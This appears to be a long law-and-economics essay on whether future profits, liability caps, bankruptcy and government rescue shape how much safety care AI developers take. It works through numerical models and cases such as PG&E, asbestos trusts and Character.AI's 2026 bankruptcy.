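Suppose the company with $90 billion of franchise value would keep 98 per cent of it after a $4 billion profit this year, 85 per cent after a $2 billion profit and 50 per cent if it broke even. If it expects to earn $2 billion, it should refuse an even bet to win or lose $2 billion. The bet would leave it with 74 per cent of its franchise value on average, about $10 billion less than if it declined.

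Now suppose the company expects to lose $2 billion, which would leave it with only 15 per cent of its franchise value, and that a $4 billion loss would leave 2 per cent. The same bet would leave it with 26 per cent on average, a gain of about $10 billion. The company should therefore take the bet, even though it does not raise expected profits.

Gilpatric and Butler use this result to reconcile two views. Economists had argued that the threat of failure makes firms cautious, while legal scholars had warned that owners gamble when bankruptcy is near. Both can be true of the same company at different times. In the care model, the troubled company has only about $13.5 billion of franchise value left, which is too little to justify any care.

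### When care itself threatens survival

A firm can become insolvent because it causes an accident or because its business does badly. Evans and Gilpatric (2017) conclude that the wish to survive makes a firm take more care when liability is the main threat, and less when poor profits are. Trout also lists tight budgets and survival motives among the things that can distort a firm's choice of care.

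A small addition to the model shows how this can happen. Let b(x) be the chance that the company runs out of cash for ordinary commercial reasons, which rises as it spends more on care, and let S be the owners' whole stake, A + F. Leaving aside the small chance that both misfortunes happen together, a company that any accident would ruin minimises

x + p(x)S + b(x)S

and stops spending when −p′(x)S = 1 + b′(x)S. The stake now appears on both sides. On the left, a larger stake makes it more valuable to avoid an accident. On the right, it makes it more dangerous to spend scarce cash on avoiding one.

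If the owners' stake is $100 billion, as before, and each extra billion spent on care adds half a percentage point to the chance of running out of cash, a dollar of care effectively costs the owners $1.50. The company then spends $288 million on care instead of $693 million, which raises the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If each extra billion adds a full percentage point, a dollar of care effectively costs the owners $2, and the company spends nothing on it.

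For smaller accidents, the prospect of losing future profits can make a company take less care. Suppose an accident would cost $8 billion, which the company could afford, and the bill would arrive years later, after a shortage of cash had passed. The chance of the accident is 50 per cent without care, and each $693 million spent on care halves it. Each $1 billion spent on care also adds one percentage point to the chance of running out of cash. A company with $10 billion of future profits to lose would spend about $1.29 billion on care, which leaves about a 14 per cent chance of an accident. Because running out of cash would cost it much more, a company with $100 billion to lose would spend only $693 million, which leaves a chance of about 25 per cent.

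Evidence from pollution suggests that a firm's cash affects how much care it takes. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American firms had more spills in years when their cash flow was low, and in the years after. They did not have more spills before years of low cash flow, which makes it less likely that the spills caused the financial trouble. In two natural experiments, spills also rose after firms' finances worsened and fell after their finances improved. But a firm that loses cash often loses expected profits as well, so these results cannot separate the effect of a tight budget from the effect of having less to lose.

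Whether expected profits make an AI developer more careful depends on how close it is to running out of money. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a great deal of testing before running out becomes a concern. A developer with large computing bills and falling revenue might cut its safety team to survive until the next funding round. Expected profits can also discourage care when delay would let competitors catch up.

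### Spending the creditors' money

Companies close to ruin might also take more care than expected. Beard (1990) pointed out that if an accident would bankrupt a company, its owners lose whatever cash is still in it. A dollar spent on care therefore costs the owners a dollar only if no accident happens, because after an accident any unspent dollar would go to creditors and victims.

The saving is trivial when accidents are rare. At a 1 per cent chance of ruin, a dollar of care costs the owners 99 cents. At a 50 per cent chance, it costs them 50 cents. Because they are in effect using their creditors' money to protect their own chance of future profits, they may then spend as much on care as society would want, or even more.

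Van 't Veld and colleagues object that sensible owners would pay themselves any spare cash in such a company as dividends before they could lose it in an accident. A dollar spent on care is then again a dollar they could have kept, so they bear the full cost of care. The objection applies most clearly to companies without debt. Where a company has lenders, loan agreements and laws against stripping assets from an insolvent business may stop the owners from taking the cash out. A developer that needs all its cash for computing may also have little to spare.

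Franchise value is harder than cash to take out of a company before a disaster, because dividends can pay out net assets but not profits that the company has yet to earn. An owner who fears a disaster can sell shares, but the buyer then has the same stake in the company's survival.

Franchise value usually comes partly from market power. A monopolist is richer than a competitive firm and so less likely to be judgment-proof, which is an advantage in dangerous industries. But in Van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, a monopolist always either takes too little care or charges too much. Protecting AI developers from competition to give them more to lose would make their customers pay for the extra deterrence.

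Owners can also reduce what they stand to lose by rearranging the business. In 1990, when it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act would in effect remove dollar limits on liability for oil spills, some shipowners prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned one tanker. Single-tanker companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading with the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991, according to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite. One Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

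An AI developer could try something similar by having a thinly funded subsidiary or an outside company run its riskiest services. But separating its future profits from the danger would be harder than it is for a shipowner, who can lose one tanker and keep trading. A specialised developer may earn nearly all its profits from the same few models that could cause the disaster.

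## What a liability cap removes once future profits are counted

In the textbook account, a liability cap reduces care only if it is lower than the company's net assets. The owners of an AI developer also stand to lose its franchise value, which could make a cap matter more or less, depending on whether they would lose that value through a court judgment or through the disaster itself.

### Two arguments that a cap changes nothing

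According to one argument, a liability cap set above everything a company owns and can raise doesn't change how much its owners lose, because the company would run out of money before reaching the cap. The reasoning is sound, but only if the cap really is higher than anything the company could pay.

The other argument is that after a disaster customers leave, staff resign and governments withdraw permits, so the owners lose nearly everything before a court hears any case. A cap limits only what courts can award, so even a cap of zero would leave almost all of the owners' loss in place. This argument works only if the profits would vanish without a judgment, and if the people deciding how much to spend on care expect that to happen.

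The two are easy to confuse because "the disaster would ruin the company anyway" could mean either. Suppose a developer would keep its customers after a disaster, but a court would award the victims $5 trillion. The damages would ruin the company, and a $20 billion cap would save it. In that case, the prospect of ruin is a reason to think the cap matters a great deal.

Supporters of nuclear liability caps cited the risk of ruin. The official commentary on the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty on liability for nuclear accidents, warned that unlimited liability could easily lead to the "ruin of the operator" without adding much to what victims received (quoted in Mondello, *Risky Activities and Strict Liability Rules*, 2010). A cap can save an operator from ruin only if the operator would lose more without it, so it is hard to argue both that companies need a cap to survive and that the cap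 makes no difference to what their owners could lose.

### The owners' loss with and without a cap

Let λ be the fraction of franchise value F that a disaster destroys even if the company pays no damages. After the accident the company has lost λF and is worth A + (1 − λ)F. If it can borrow or sell shares against its surviving profits, it can pay damages up to that amount. Without a cap, the owners' total loss is

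L = λF + min(H, A + (1 − λ)F)

A cap K limits the damages but not the loss of business, so with a cap the owners lose

L = λF + min(H, K, A + (1 − λ)F)

If λ is 0, all the future profits survive and the company can use them to pay, but if λ is 1, it has only its net assets to pay with.

The example is an invented company with $50 billion of net assets and $950 billion of franchise value. A disaster would do $5 trillion of harm, as in Dean Ball's imagined cyberattack, and the company's liability is capped at $20 billion, a little more than the nuclear industry's cap. As before, the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent if the company spends nothing on care, and each $693 million it spends halves that chance. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

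| λ | Damages paid, no cap | Damages paid, cap | Owners' loss, no cap | Owners' loss, cap | Chance of accident, no cap | Chance of accident, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 715 | 20 | 1,000 | 305 | 0.1% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 970 | 0.1% | 0.103% |

Without a cap, the owners lose $1 trillion whatever λ is, because the harm is five times as large as everything they have. The company spends about $3 billion on care in each case.

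With the cap, the company's spending on care depends almost entirely on λ, the share of franchise value that a disaster would destroy. If customers would stay, the owners have only $20 billion to lose, so the company spends nothing on care and expected harm rises from $5 billion to $100 billion. If the disaster would destroy 30 per cent of the franchise value, the chance of an accident slightly more than triples. If it would destroy the entire franchise value, the company cuts its spending on care by only about $30 million, and expected harm rises by about $155 million.

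A liability cap reduces victims' compensation by exactly the amount it saves the owners. When the cap barely weakens deterrence, victims also lose little, because the company had little left to pay them beyond the cap.

The argument that a disaster would ruin the company anyway therefore works only if λ is very high. In this example, the cap raises the chance of an accident by less than a tenth only if the disaster would destroy at least about 94 per cent of the franchise value even without a court judgment. If the disaster would destroy half, the cap roughly doubles the chance. The chance also doubles if the owners think λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because they then expect to lose $495 billion in a disaster with the cap.

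The cap can also remove the incentive to limit the damage from an accident. Suppose better preparation would reduce the harm from $800 billion to $100 billion, and customers would stay in either case. Without a cap, the preparation would save the owners $700 billion if an accident happened. If the chance of an accident were 0.1 per cent, they would pay up to $700 million for that preparation. With a $20 billion cap, they would owe $20 billion either way, so it would save them nothing.

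### When more to lose makes a cap matter more

If the company had no franchise value and $50 billion of net assets, its owners would lose $50 billion in an accident without the cap and $20 billion with it. In the care model, neither loss is large enough to justify any spending on care, so the chance of an accident is 2 per cent in both cases. The cap doesn't weaken deterrence here because liability had no deterrent effect without it.

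If the company also has $950 billion of future profits that would survive a disaster, it can pay $1 trillion in damages. It is then much less judgment-proof, and the threat of liability alone reduces the chance of an accident to 0.1 per cent. A $20 billion liability cap cancels the whole improvement. A low cap therefore matters more when a company can use future profits to pay damages.

Future profits make the cap matter less only if the disaster would destroy them even without a judgment. Each extra dollar of franchise value adds λ dollars to the loss that remains under the cap and 1 − λ dollars to the loss that the cap removes.

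A very high market value is therefore no evidence that a cap would be harmless. Suppose again that AI models account for a tenth of Alphabet's $3.4 trillion franchise value, and that a disaster would destroy only that tenth. If the harm were $5 trillion, Alphabet's owners would lose all $3.8 trillion without a cap, but only about $360 billion with a $20 billion cap. In the care model, the chance of an accident would be more than ten times as high with the cap. The same cap might hardly change the behaviour of a smaller, specialised developer whose customers would all leave after a disaster.

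These results assume that investors would lend to the company or buy its shares after the disaster. If they refused, any bill above $50 billion would close the hypothetical company and cost its owners the full $1 trillion. A $60 billion cap would then not change how much care the company takes, because a $60 billion bill would still ruin it. A $40 billion cap would let the company survive and could cut the owners' loss to as little as $40 billion. Lawmakers choosing between the two caps would have to guess whether investors would fund the company in the weeks after a disaster.

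### When a cap could improve care

A cap can also help if a company would otherwise be too careful. Dari-Mattiacci (2006), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, assumes that a company pays either the cap or whatever assets it has left after spending on precautions, whichever is smaller. In the notation used here, and with no franchise value, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(K, A − x)

The term A − x reflects Beard's point that victims cannot collect money a company has already spent on care. A company may therefore spend so much on care that it can no longer pay for an accident it could otherwise have afforded. A cap within its means can make it prefer to spend less on care and stay solvent.

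A liability cap helps only when a company would otherwise take too much care. Dari-Mattiacci notes that a cap makes the problem worse when a company takes too little. In an industry with many companies, a single cap also weakens the incentive to take care for those that could have paid damages in full.

Fear of losing franchise value can also make a company take too much care. The earlier company with $10 billion of net assets, which could not raise money, spent too much on preventing a $20 billion accident. If its customers would stay after an accident, a $10 billion cap would stop the excess spending. But if the accident would do $500 billion of harm, the same cap would raise the chance of an accident from 1 to 2 per cent. The company would save $693 million on care, and expected harm would rise by $5 billion. Proposals to cap AI liability are mainly about accidents of this larger size.

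### Trout's $200 billion

In 2024 Trout proposed a liability cap for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for these events, and nobody else would be liable. Trout argued that insolvency already limits what victims can collect, so setting the cap well above what developers could pay and requiring them to buy insurance would be an improvement.

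That is correct for a company in the textbook model. If it has $10 billion and must buy $20 billion of insurance, its premiums will reflect twice as much harm as it could have paid for on its own, provided the insurer can see how careful the company is.

Trout also suggested that raising the cap much above $200 billion would probably lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care, because their spending on safety against such rare disasters is unlikely to respond much to a higher cap.

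At the mid-2025 valuations, a $200 billion cap was more than three times Anthropic's total value. By November 2026 it was less than the company's net assets of about $250 billion, and about a ninth of its first-day market value. It therefore no longer meets the condition that a cap be well above what developers could pay. The next table applies the formula to Anthropic, again for $5 trillion of harm. It shows the owners' loss in billions of dollars and, in brackets, the chance of an accident in the care model.

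| λ | No cap | $200 billion cap | $20 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,750 (0.057%) | 200 (0.5%) | 20 (2%) |
| 0.3 | 1,750 (0.057%) | 650 (0.15%) | 470 (0.21%) |
| 1 | 1,750 (0.057%) | 1,700 (0.059%) | 1,520 (0.066%) |

If customers would stay after an accident, removing a $200 billion liability cap would make one almost nine times less likely. That is far from what Trout expects, but it depends on every halving of the risk costing the same. If no amount of spending could bring the chance of an accident below 0.4 per cent, removing the cap would reduce it only from 0.9 to about 0.46 per cent. Trout offers $200 billion as an example and does not estimate how quickly useful safety spending runs out, so the figure is best read as a guess.

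Less activity may also be desirable when a technology is dangerous. Suppose a model would earn its developer $3 billion but has a 0.4 per cent chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster, and no testing can reduce that chance. The expected harm is $20 billion. Owners who could lose only $200 billion expect to lose $800 million, so they release the model. Owners who could lose $1.75 trillion expect to lose $7 billion, so they hold it back. Unless the model is worth more than $17 billion to its users, society is better off without it, and the higher cap helps by preventing its release, even though it makes no model safer.

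### Could developers pay $20 billion?

A year later, Trout asked whether AI developers would be judgment-proof if they owed $20 billion. That figure was a rough upper limit on what commercial insurers could cover for one company, not a forecast of the harm. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several such policies.

By then Trout worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. The article states that the company did not fund the research, but the article recommends compulsory insurance, from which such a company could profit. However, an insurer would have preferred a different finding on judgment-proofness, because inability to pay is the standard reason for requiring companies to insure.

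Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion. Smaller developers such as Mistral, then worth about $6 billion, probably could not. xAI had a very rich backer in Elon Musk, as well as valuable computing equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI were the doubtful cases, because they would have needed new money from investors who might instead have rushed to get out.

Trout concluded, with some surprise, that inability to pay was a smaller problem than the 2024 paper had assumed, and that other pressures on developers, including competition, mattered more. Trout also criticised the standard model for ignoring future profits. Trout's gut feeling was that neither Musk nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would act much differently if his company had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

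The formula partly supports that intuition. A company that sells $20 billion of shares and keeps the cash has more net assets, but its original owners' stake is worth the same as before. The extra cash gives victims more to collect, but if a disaster would wipe out the original owners either way, it gives them no new reason to be careful.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the doubtful cases of 2025, would now pass the test easily. Anthropic's net assets are about twelve times $20 billion, and OpenAI raised six times that sum in a single funding round in March 2026, so neither would have to rely on frightened investors. A developer worth only a few billion dollars would still fail.

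But a $20 billion cap protects the companies that can easily pay $20 billion, so Trout's later finding undermines the assumption that made the earlier proposal look harmless. To exceed anything Anthropic could pay, a cap would have to be above $250 billion if all its customers would leave after a disaster, and above $1.75 trillion if they would all stay. On Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers together had only about $1.1 trillion in surplus, the capital they hold to absorb losses, and it has to back all their other policies too. For the largest developers, no cap can be both low enough to insure in full and too high to weaken deterrence.

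Lawmakers can require insurance without capping liability. The Paris Convention now sets a minimum of €700 million for a nuclear operator's liability, rather than a maximum. Some member countries place no limit on an operator's liability and require insurance for only part of it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020). An AI developer could carry $20 billion of insurance and remain liable for any damage above that amount. Insurers would know their maximum loss, and the owners' stake would still be at risk.

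### Strict liability in exchange for a cap

Supporters of caps can fairly object that these comparisons make uncapped liability look better than it is. They seldom propose a cap alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act and Trout's proposal, companies accept strict liability in exchange for the cap. A developer without a cap might escape liability altogether, because victims usually have to prove that its negligence caused their loss. After a cyberattack, for example, a court might blame the criminal who used the model rather than the company that built it.

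Let q be the chance that victims would win full damages under existing law. The owners then expect to lose λF + q·min(H, A + (1 − λ)F) in a disaster. If strict liability makes damages certain but the cap limits them to K, the exchange strengthens deterrence when

K > q·(A + (1 − λ)F)

provided that the harm is more than the company could pay and the cap is less.

For the hypothetical company worth $1 trillion, a $20 billion cap with strict liability deters more than existing law only if victims now have less than a 2 per cent chance of winning. This assumes that customers would stay after a disaster. If the disaster would destroy 30 per cent of the franchise value, the break-even chance rises to 2.8 per cent. If it would destroy all of the franchise value, the break-even chance rises to 40 per cent, because victims could win only the remaining $50 billion.

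A $200 billion cap is a much better bargain. The break-even chance is then 20 per cent if customers would stay and 28 per cent if the disaster would destroy 30 per cent of the franchise value. If the disaster would destroy all of the franchise value, the exchange always strengthens deterrence, because the company could never pay as much as the cap. With so few precedents, nobody knows q for an AI disaster. It could easily be below 20 per cent, but if it were below 2 per cent, victims could expect almost nothing under existing law.

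The formula assumes the company can't change its odds of losing a negligence case, but it can improve them by being careful. Suppose customers would stay and the standard of care is clear. Without a cap, the invented company would spend up to about $4 billion to meet the standard, because its best alternative is to fall short of it, spending $3 billion on care and still expecting $1 billion in damages. With a $20 billion cap, it would spend no more than $400 million to meet the standard, so a low cap weakens negligence law as well.

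Economic theory does not settle whether negligence or strict liability is better when a company cannot pay in full. Negligence did better in the earlier example with a clear standard of care, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money and not just effort. Strict liability does not require a cap, and some Paris Convention countries impose it for nuclear accidents without limiting the amount.

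### A cap combined with a safety contract

Mondello goes further and argues that strict liability can work better with a cap than without one. In the model, a regulator hires a private operator to provide a dangerous public service, such as nuclear power. The regulator can observe how much effort the operator puts into safety, but doesn't know how much that effort costs the operator or how much money the operator has. To attract a skilled operator, who can provide safety at low cost, the regulator offers a choice of contracts, each specifying a level of safety and a payment.

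Without a cap, an operator that has an accident loses everything it owns. The same contract is therefore riskier for a rich operator than for a poor one, so the regulator cannot design contracts that reliably separate skilled operators from unskilled ones, and skilled operators may decide not to bid. If the cap is lower than any operator's wealth, they all risk the same sum and their wealth no longer matters. The skilled operator then provides as much safety as the regulator would have chosen with full information, though the regulator has to pay it more than its costs. An unskilled operator provides less safety. *Strict Liability, Capped Strict Liability, and Care Effort under Asymmetric Information* (Mondello, 2012) reaches the same conclusion.

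In this model, the regulator obtains care by specifying and paying for it, and the cap only makes the contract easier to design. AI developers have no such contract when they sell their models to the public, so a cap alone would not give them this benefit. A licensing agency could come closer to this arrangement if it approved models only after checking specified precautions, but it would have to know which precautions make a model safe. Mondello assumes that a regulator can check safety effort by inspecting facilities regularly, which is much easier at a power station than at a company training a new kind of AI model.

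## Who loses when a company's shares are wiped out

In the model, a judgment larger than a company's value wipes out its owners' stake, and the people who choose how much care to take bear that loss. But in practice, existing shareholders sometimes keep part of a bankrupt company, governments sometimes rescue failing companies, and executives may have sold many of their shares years before the disaster.

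### The order of payment

An American company that cannot pay its debts usually files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it keep operating while it works out what each creditor will get. The existing managers normally stay in charge, and only they may propose a plan for at least the first few months.

Filing for bankruptcy immediately halts almost every lawsuit against the company. Victims who were suing in dozens of courts must bring their claims into the bankruptcy case, where a judge can estimate the total without waiting for each trial. Government agencies can still enforce safety rules, so a regulator could order the company to switch off a dangerous model.

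Secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets such as chips or buildings, are paid first, from the value of those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including new loans that keep the business running, and then certain wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims. This group includes bondholders, suppliers, landlords and injury victims, who never chose to extend the company credit. Shareholders come last and normally get nothing unless the creditors are paid in full or agree to accept less.

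The invented company with $950 billion of franchise value has $50 billion of net assets, made up of $150 billion of assets less $40 billion owed to secured lenders and $60 billion owed to unsecured ones. If a disaster does $5 trillion of harm and destroys 30 per cent of the franchise value, the business is left worth $815 billion. Ignoring legal costs, the secured lenders take $40 billion, and the victims and unsecured lenders share the other $775 billion. Their claims total $5.06 trillion, so they get about 15 cents on the dollar. Victims receive about $766 billion, the unsecured lenders about $9 billion and the shareholders nothing.

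The victims receive $51 billion more than the earlier formula implied, because the unsecured lenders share the losses and lose that amount themselves. This gives those lenders their own reason to ask how carefully the company tests its models. If they demand collateral instead, they are repaid before the victims and have less reason to ask.

### Value destroyed and value transferred

The owners in this example lose $1 trillion, but only $285 billion of it disappears, and the rest passes to the victims. The company doesn't have $766 billion in cash, so it would pay mostly in shares. The court would cancel the old shares and the company would issue new ones, probably to a trust that sells them gradually on the victims' behalf. Future profits would then help compensate the victims instead of going to the old owners.

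If the company closed instead and sold its $150 billion of assets at full value, the victims would get only about $109 billion. They would gain a great deal from keeping the company in business, even though it had harmed them, and once they owned it they might even oppose safety rules that reduced its profits. The old owners would lose the same amount whether the company closed or reorganised, so the difference between the two gives them no extra reason to take care.

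A court can also approve the sale of the business to a new owner, usually free of most old claims. The victims then have a claim on the sale price but not on the later profits. If several bidders compete, the price should reflect the profits they expect.

A government could transfer value from shareholders without bankrupting the company. *Mandatory Equity Issuances as a First-Best Solution to Punishing Corporate Misconduct* (Atkinson, 2024) models a prosecutor who makes a company sell new shares to pay its fine. Given the choice, managers in the model prefer to borrow the money, but this makes insolvency more likely, so prosecutors are more reluctant to impose large fines. Selling shares puts the whole cost on existing owners and adds no debt, so the prosecutor can fine the company for all the harm it did, up to its market value. This works only if investors will buy the shares.

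### What would be left of an AI developer

Employees can still leave a bankrupt company, even when bankruptcy stops creditors from seizing its computers, and rivals will pay a great deal for the best ones. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of staff, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). A developer in bankruptcy could offer its researchers cash to stay, but its shares would no longer give them a reason to.

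Customers can also leave. Many could move to another company's model within weeks, and those who handle sensitive data would have good reason to.

Models and code would survive, because a buyer can copy and run them without the original staff. But they lose value quickly as rivals release better ones, and regulators might forbid anyone to run the model that caused the disaster. Data centres would keep their value as long as someone wanted the computing power. Alphabet and Microsoft own many of theirs, but a developer that rents its computers has none to sell.

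A bankrupt company can keep a computing contract by making up missed payments, or drop it and leave the supplier with a claim for damages. Anthropic has about $895 billion of commitments, so dropping contracts could make the reorganised company much more valuable. But the suppliers' claims would generally rank equally with the victims'. Suppose $250 billion were available to pay victims with claims of $500 billion. If suppliers also claimed $250 billion for the losses that remained after they rented their chips to someone else, the victims would get only about $167 billion.

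### Asbestos and PG&E

Asbestos lawsuits come close to a natural experiment in transferring value without destroying it. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so victims were suing over work that companies had stopped doing more than twenty years earlier. Taillard (2008), in *Thriving in the midst of financial distress?*, studied 270 listed companies that faced a surge of claims after the Supreme Court rejected two mass settlements in the late 1990s. Insurance protected most of them. Only 15 companies got into financial trouble because of the claims, and those 15 still had profitable operations.

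Twelve of the 15 companies put at least the part of their business facing asbestos claims into Chapter 11. The law lets such a company finance a trust for present and future victims and leave bankruptcy with no further asbestos liability. Shares in the distressed companies fell by about 70 per cent in the first year of trouble. By the end of the trouble, on average five years later, shareholders had done 18 per cent better on average than other shareholders in their industry, while the median shareholder had done about the same. With so few companies, neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

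In a third of the distressed Chapter 11 cases, shareholders did much worse than the average and lost almost everything. About half of the 15 companies replaced their managers when the trouble began, and the number of employees per dollar of sales fell by about a quarter.

Taillard estimates that financial distress itself cost the median company only 3.3 per cent of its value, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. An AI developer could hardly count on losing so little, because its customers might be using the model that caused the disaster, whereas the asbestos defendants' customers had no reason to fear the products they were buying at the time. For the same reason, Taillard left out the earlier bankruptcies of asbestos producers, where the lawsuits had damaged the business as well as its finances.

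PG&E's power lines started several of the wildfires that struck northern California in 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company was still selling electricity, the service that had caused the harm, when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It settled with victims, insurers and local governments for about $25.5 billion. Of that, $13.5 billion was for a trust for fire victims, half in cash and half in shares that amounted to about 22 per cent of the company.

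PG&E's old shareholders kept their shares through the bankruptcy. The company paid for the settlements partly by borrowing and selling new shares, and the old shareholders still owned a little over a quarter of it when it left bankruptcy in July 2020. Each share was then worth about $9, compared with about $48 on the day before the Camp Fire, so they had lost around $20 billion, or four fifths of the value of their stake.

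In the care model, owners who expect to lose four fifths of a $100 billion stake spend $223 million less on care than owners who expect to lose all of it, which raises the chance of an accident from 1 to 1.25 per cent. Bankruptcy on PG&E's terms would therefore weaken the deterrent only moderately.

The victims fared worse than the size of the settlement suggests, because at $9 a share the trust's shares were worth about $4.3 billion, not the intended $6.75 billion.

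PG&E also had two advantages that an AI developer would lack. Its customers could not easily buy electricity over another company's wires. California had created a $21 billion fund to help utilities pay for later fires. PG&E could join only if it resolved its bankruptcy by the end of June 2020, which gave everyone involved a strong reason to settle.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with AI versions of fictional characters, had neither advantage. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December it announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform, brand and models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A court still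 has to approve both sales, at a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December.

The bids add up to about $52 million. The company had more than $50 million of debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and the costs of the bankruptcy come out of the proceeds first. Shareholders can therefore expect little or nothing.

The harm Character.ai was accused of may not be what ruined it. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's own court filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Families had sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and the company settled several of these lawsuits in early 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

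The figures support that. Revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, according to 404 Media's account of the filings, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company moved to cheaper chips, stopped developing its own models from scratch and cut staff, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Many employees had left because they doubted it would survive.

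In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with Character.AI and hired both of its founders, along with 30 of its roughly 130 employees. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the 2023 funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The employees then took ownership of what remained of the company, EM360Tech reports.

One of the teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, had died in February 2024, and his mother sued that October. The investors collected their money between his death and the lawsuit. She sued the founders and Google as well as the company, so the founders could still be held liable. But if ownership had not changed again by 2026, the shares that became worthless belonged to employees who had stayed at the company.

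*Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* (Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau) reports that about a year after its founders left, the company was still discussing a new investment at a valuation above $1 billion. Character.AI's fall shows how quickly an AI company can lose its franchise value, but we can't infer from it how much of that value a disaster would have destroyed in a healthy business.

### Government rescue

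A government might decide that it cannot let a leading AI developer close. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces may depend on its models, and officials may fear falling behind a foreign rival. They may also need the company's engineers to stop an ongoing disaster.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, arguing that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. His argument is persuasive for an ordinary commercial failure, but would be less so if one company were far ahead of the rest or if a disaster had frightened customers away from all of them.

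A government can rescue a company without rescuing its shareholders. In 2009 the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors and took roughly 61 per cent of a new company that bought the profitable parts of the old one. The old company's shareholders lost their entire investment, and people already injured in accidents involving GM cars were left with unsecured claims against the old company. In the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, by contrast, the government took a 79.9 per cent stake and left the rest with the existing shareholders.

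The terms of a rescue determine how much it weakens deterrence. Let g be the chance of a rescue after a ruinous accident, and s the fraction of their stake that shareholders would keep in one. If they would otherwise lose everything, they expect to lose

L = (1 − gs)(A + F)

Suppose the stake is $100 billion and the chance of rescue is 50 per cent. If a rescue would preserve 80 per cent of the stake, the owners' expected loss from an accident is $60 billion, and in the care model the chance of an accident rises from 1 to about 1.7 per cent. If a rescue would preserve 20 per cent, the chance of an accident rises only to 1.1 per cent. If the government would cancel the old shares, the prospect of rescue does not weaken the owners' incentive to take care.

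Officials might find it hard to insist on those terms during an emergency, when a quick loan would keep the company running and a fight with shareholders could delay the loan. A law that made cancellation a condition of any rescue would help, if investors believed the government would enforce it. Lenders who expect the government to repay them would still have less reason to ask about safety, even if shareholders would lose everything.

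Officials can also help a company more quietly by reducing its penalties. Atkinson (2023), in *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure*, found that US courts reduced criminal fines over concerns about ability to pay for 54.2 per cent of the financially distressed companies they sentenced between 2002 and 2020, and for about a fifth of the solvent ones. Federal bodies whose policies allow such reductions impose at least 96 per cent of federal penalties by value.

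The memory-chip maker Hynix pleaded guilty to price fixing in 2005. Sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of between $268 million and $537 million, but Hynix was fined $185 million, payable over five years without interest. Officials worried that a larger fine would endanger the company because it had more debt falling due that year than cash. This reasoning in effect ignored its future profits. Hynix was profitable and its shares were worth $2.16 billion, so it could probably have borrowed the money to pay a larger fine.

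These policies cover government penalties. They do not bind private victims who sue for damages, so they would matter most if a fine were the main punishment for an AI disaster.

### Investors, founders and staff

Many of a large company's shareholders also own shares in its rivals. If the invented company closes and rivals gain 60 per cent of its $950 billion franchise value, an investor who owns 1 per cent of every developer loses $10 billion on that company and gains $5.7 billion on the others. That investor has less to fear from the company's ruin than the company's founders do.

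But diversified investors also own the businesses that a disaster would damage. If those businesses bore half of the $5 trillion harm, an investor with 1 per cent of them would lose another $25 billion. Strict new rules after the disaster could reduce the rivals' profits too. A diversified pension fund might therefore want the developer to take more care than its founders want, but the fund seldom has any say in how long a company tests a model.

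Founders have more influence and usually much more of their wealth in one company. But a founder who has sold $1 billion of shares and still holds $20 billion would lose 95 per cent of that fortune in a wipe-out and remain extremely rich. Disgrace or prison might frighten that founder more than the financial loss.

An executive who owns 1 per cent of a company bears 1 per cent of the cost of testing and 1 per cent of the loss from an accident, so they weigh the two as a sole owner would, and a small stake does not in itself make them careless. Their incentive to test weakens when they expect to sell their shares after the savings from testing less have raised the share price but before an accident can happen.

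Suppose the executives of a company worth $100 billion plan to sell half of their shares in that interval. They count the full cost of care but only half of the potential loss, or $50 billion. In the model, that is too little to justify any care, so they take none and the chance of an accident is 2 per cent instead of 1. The incentive would return if buyers could see how careful the company was, because they would pay less for shares in a careless one, but outsiders can rarely judge a developer's testing that well.

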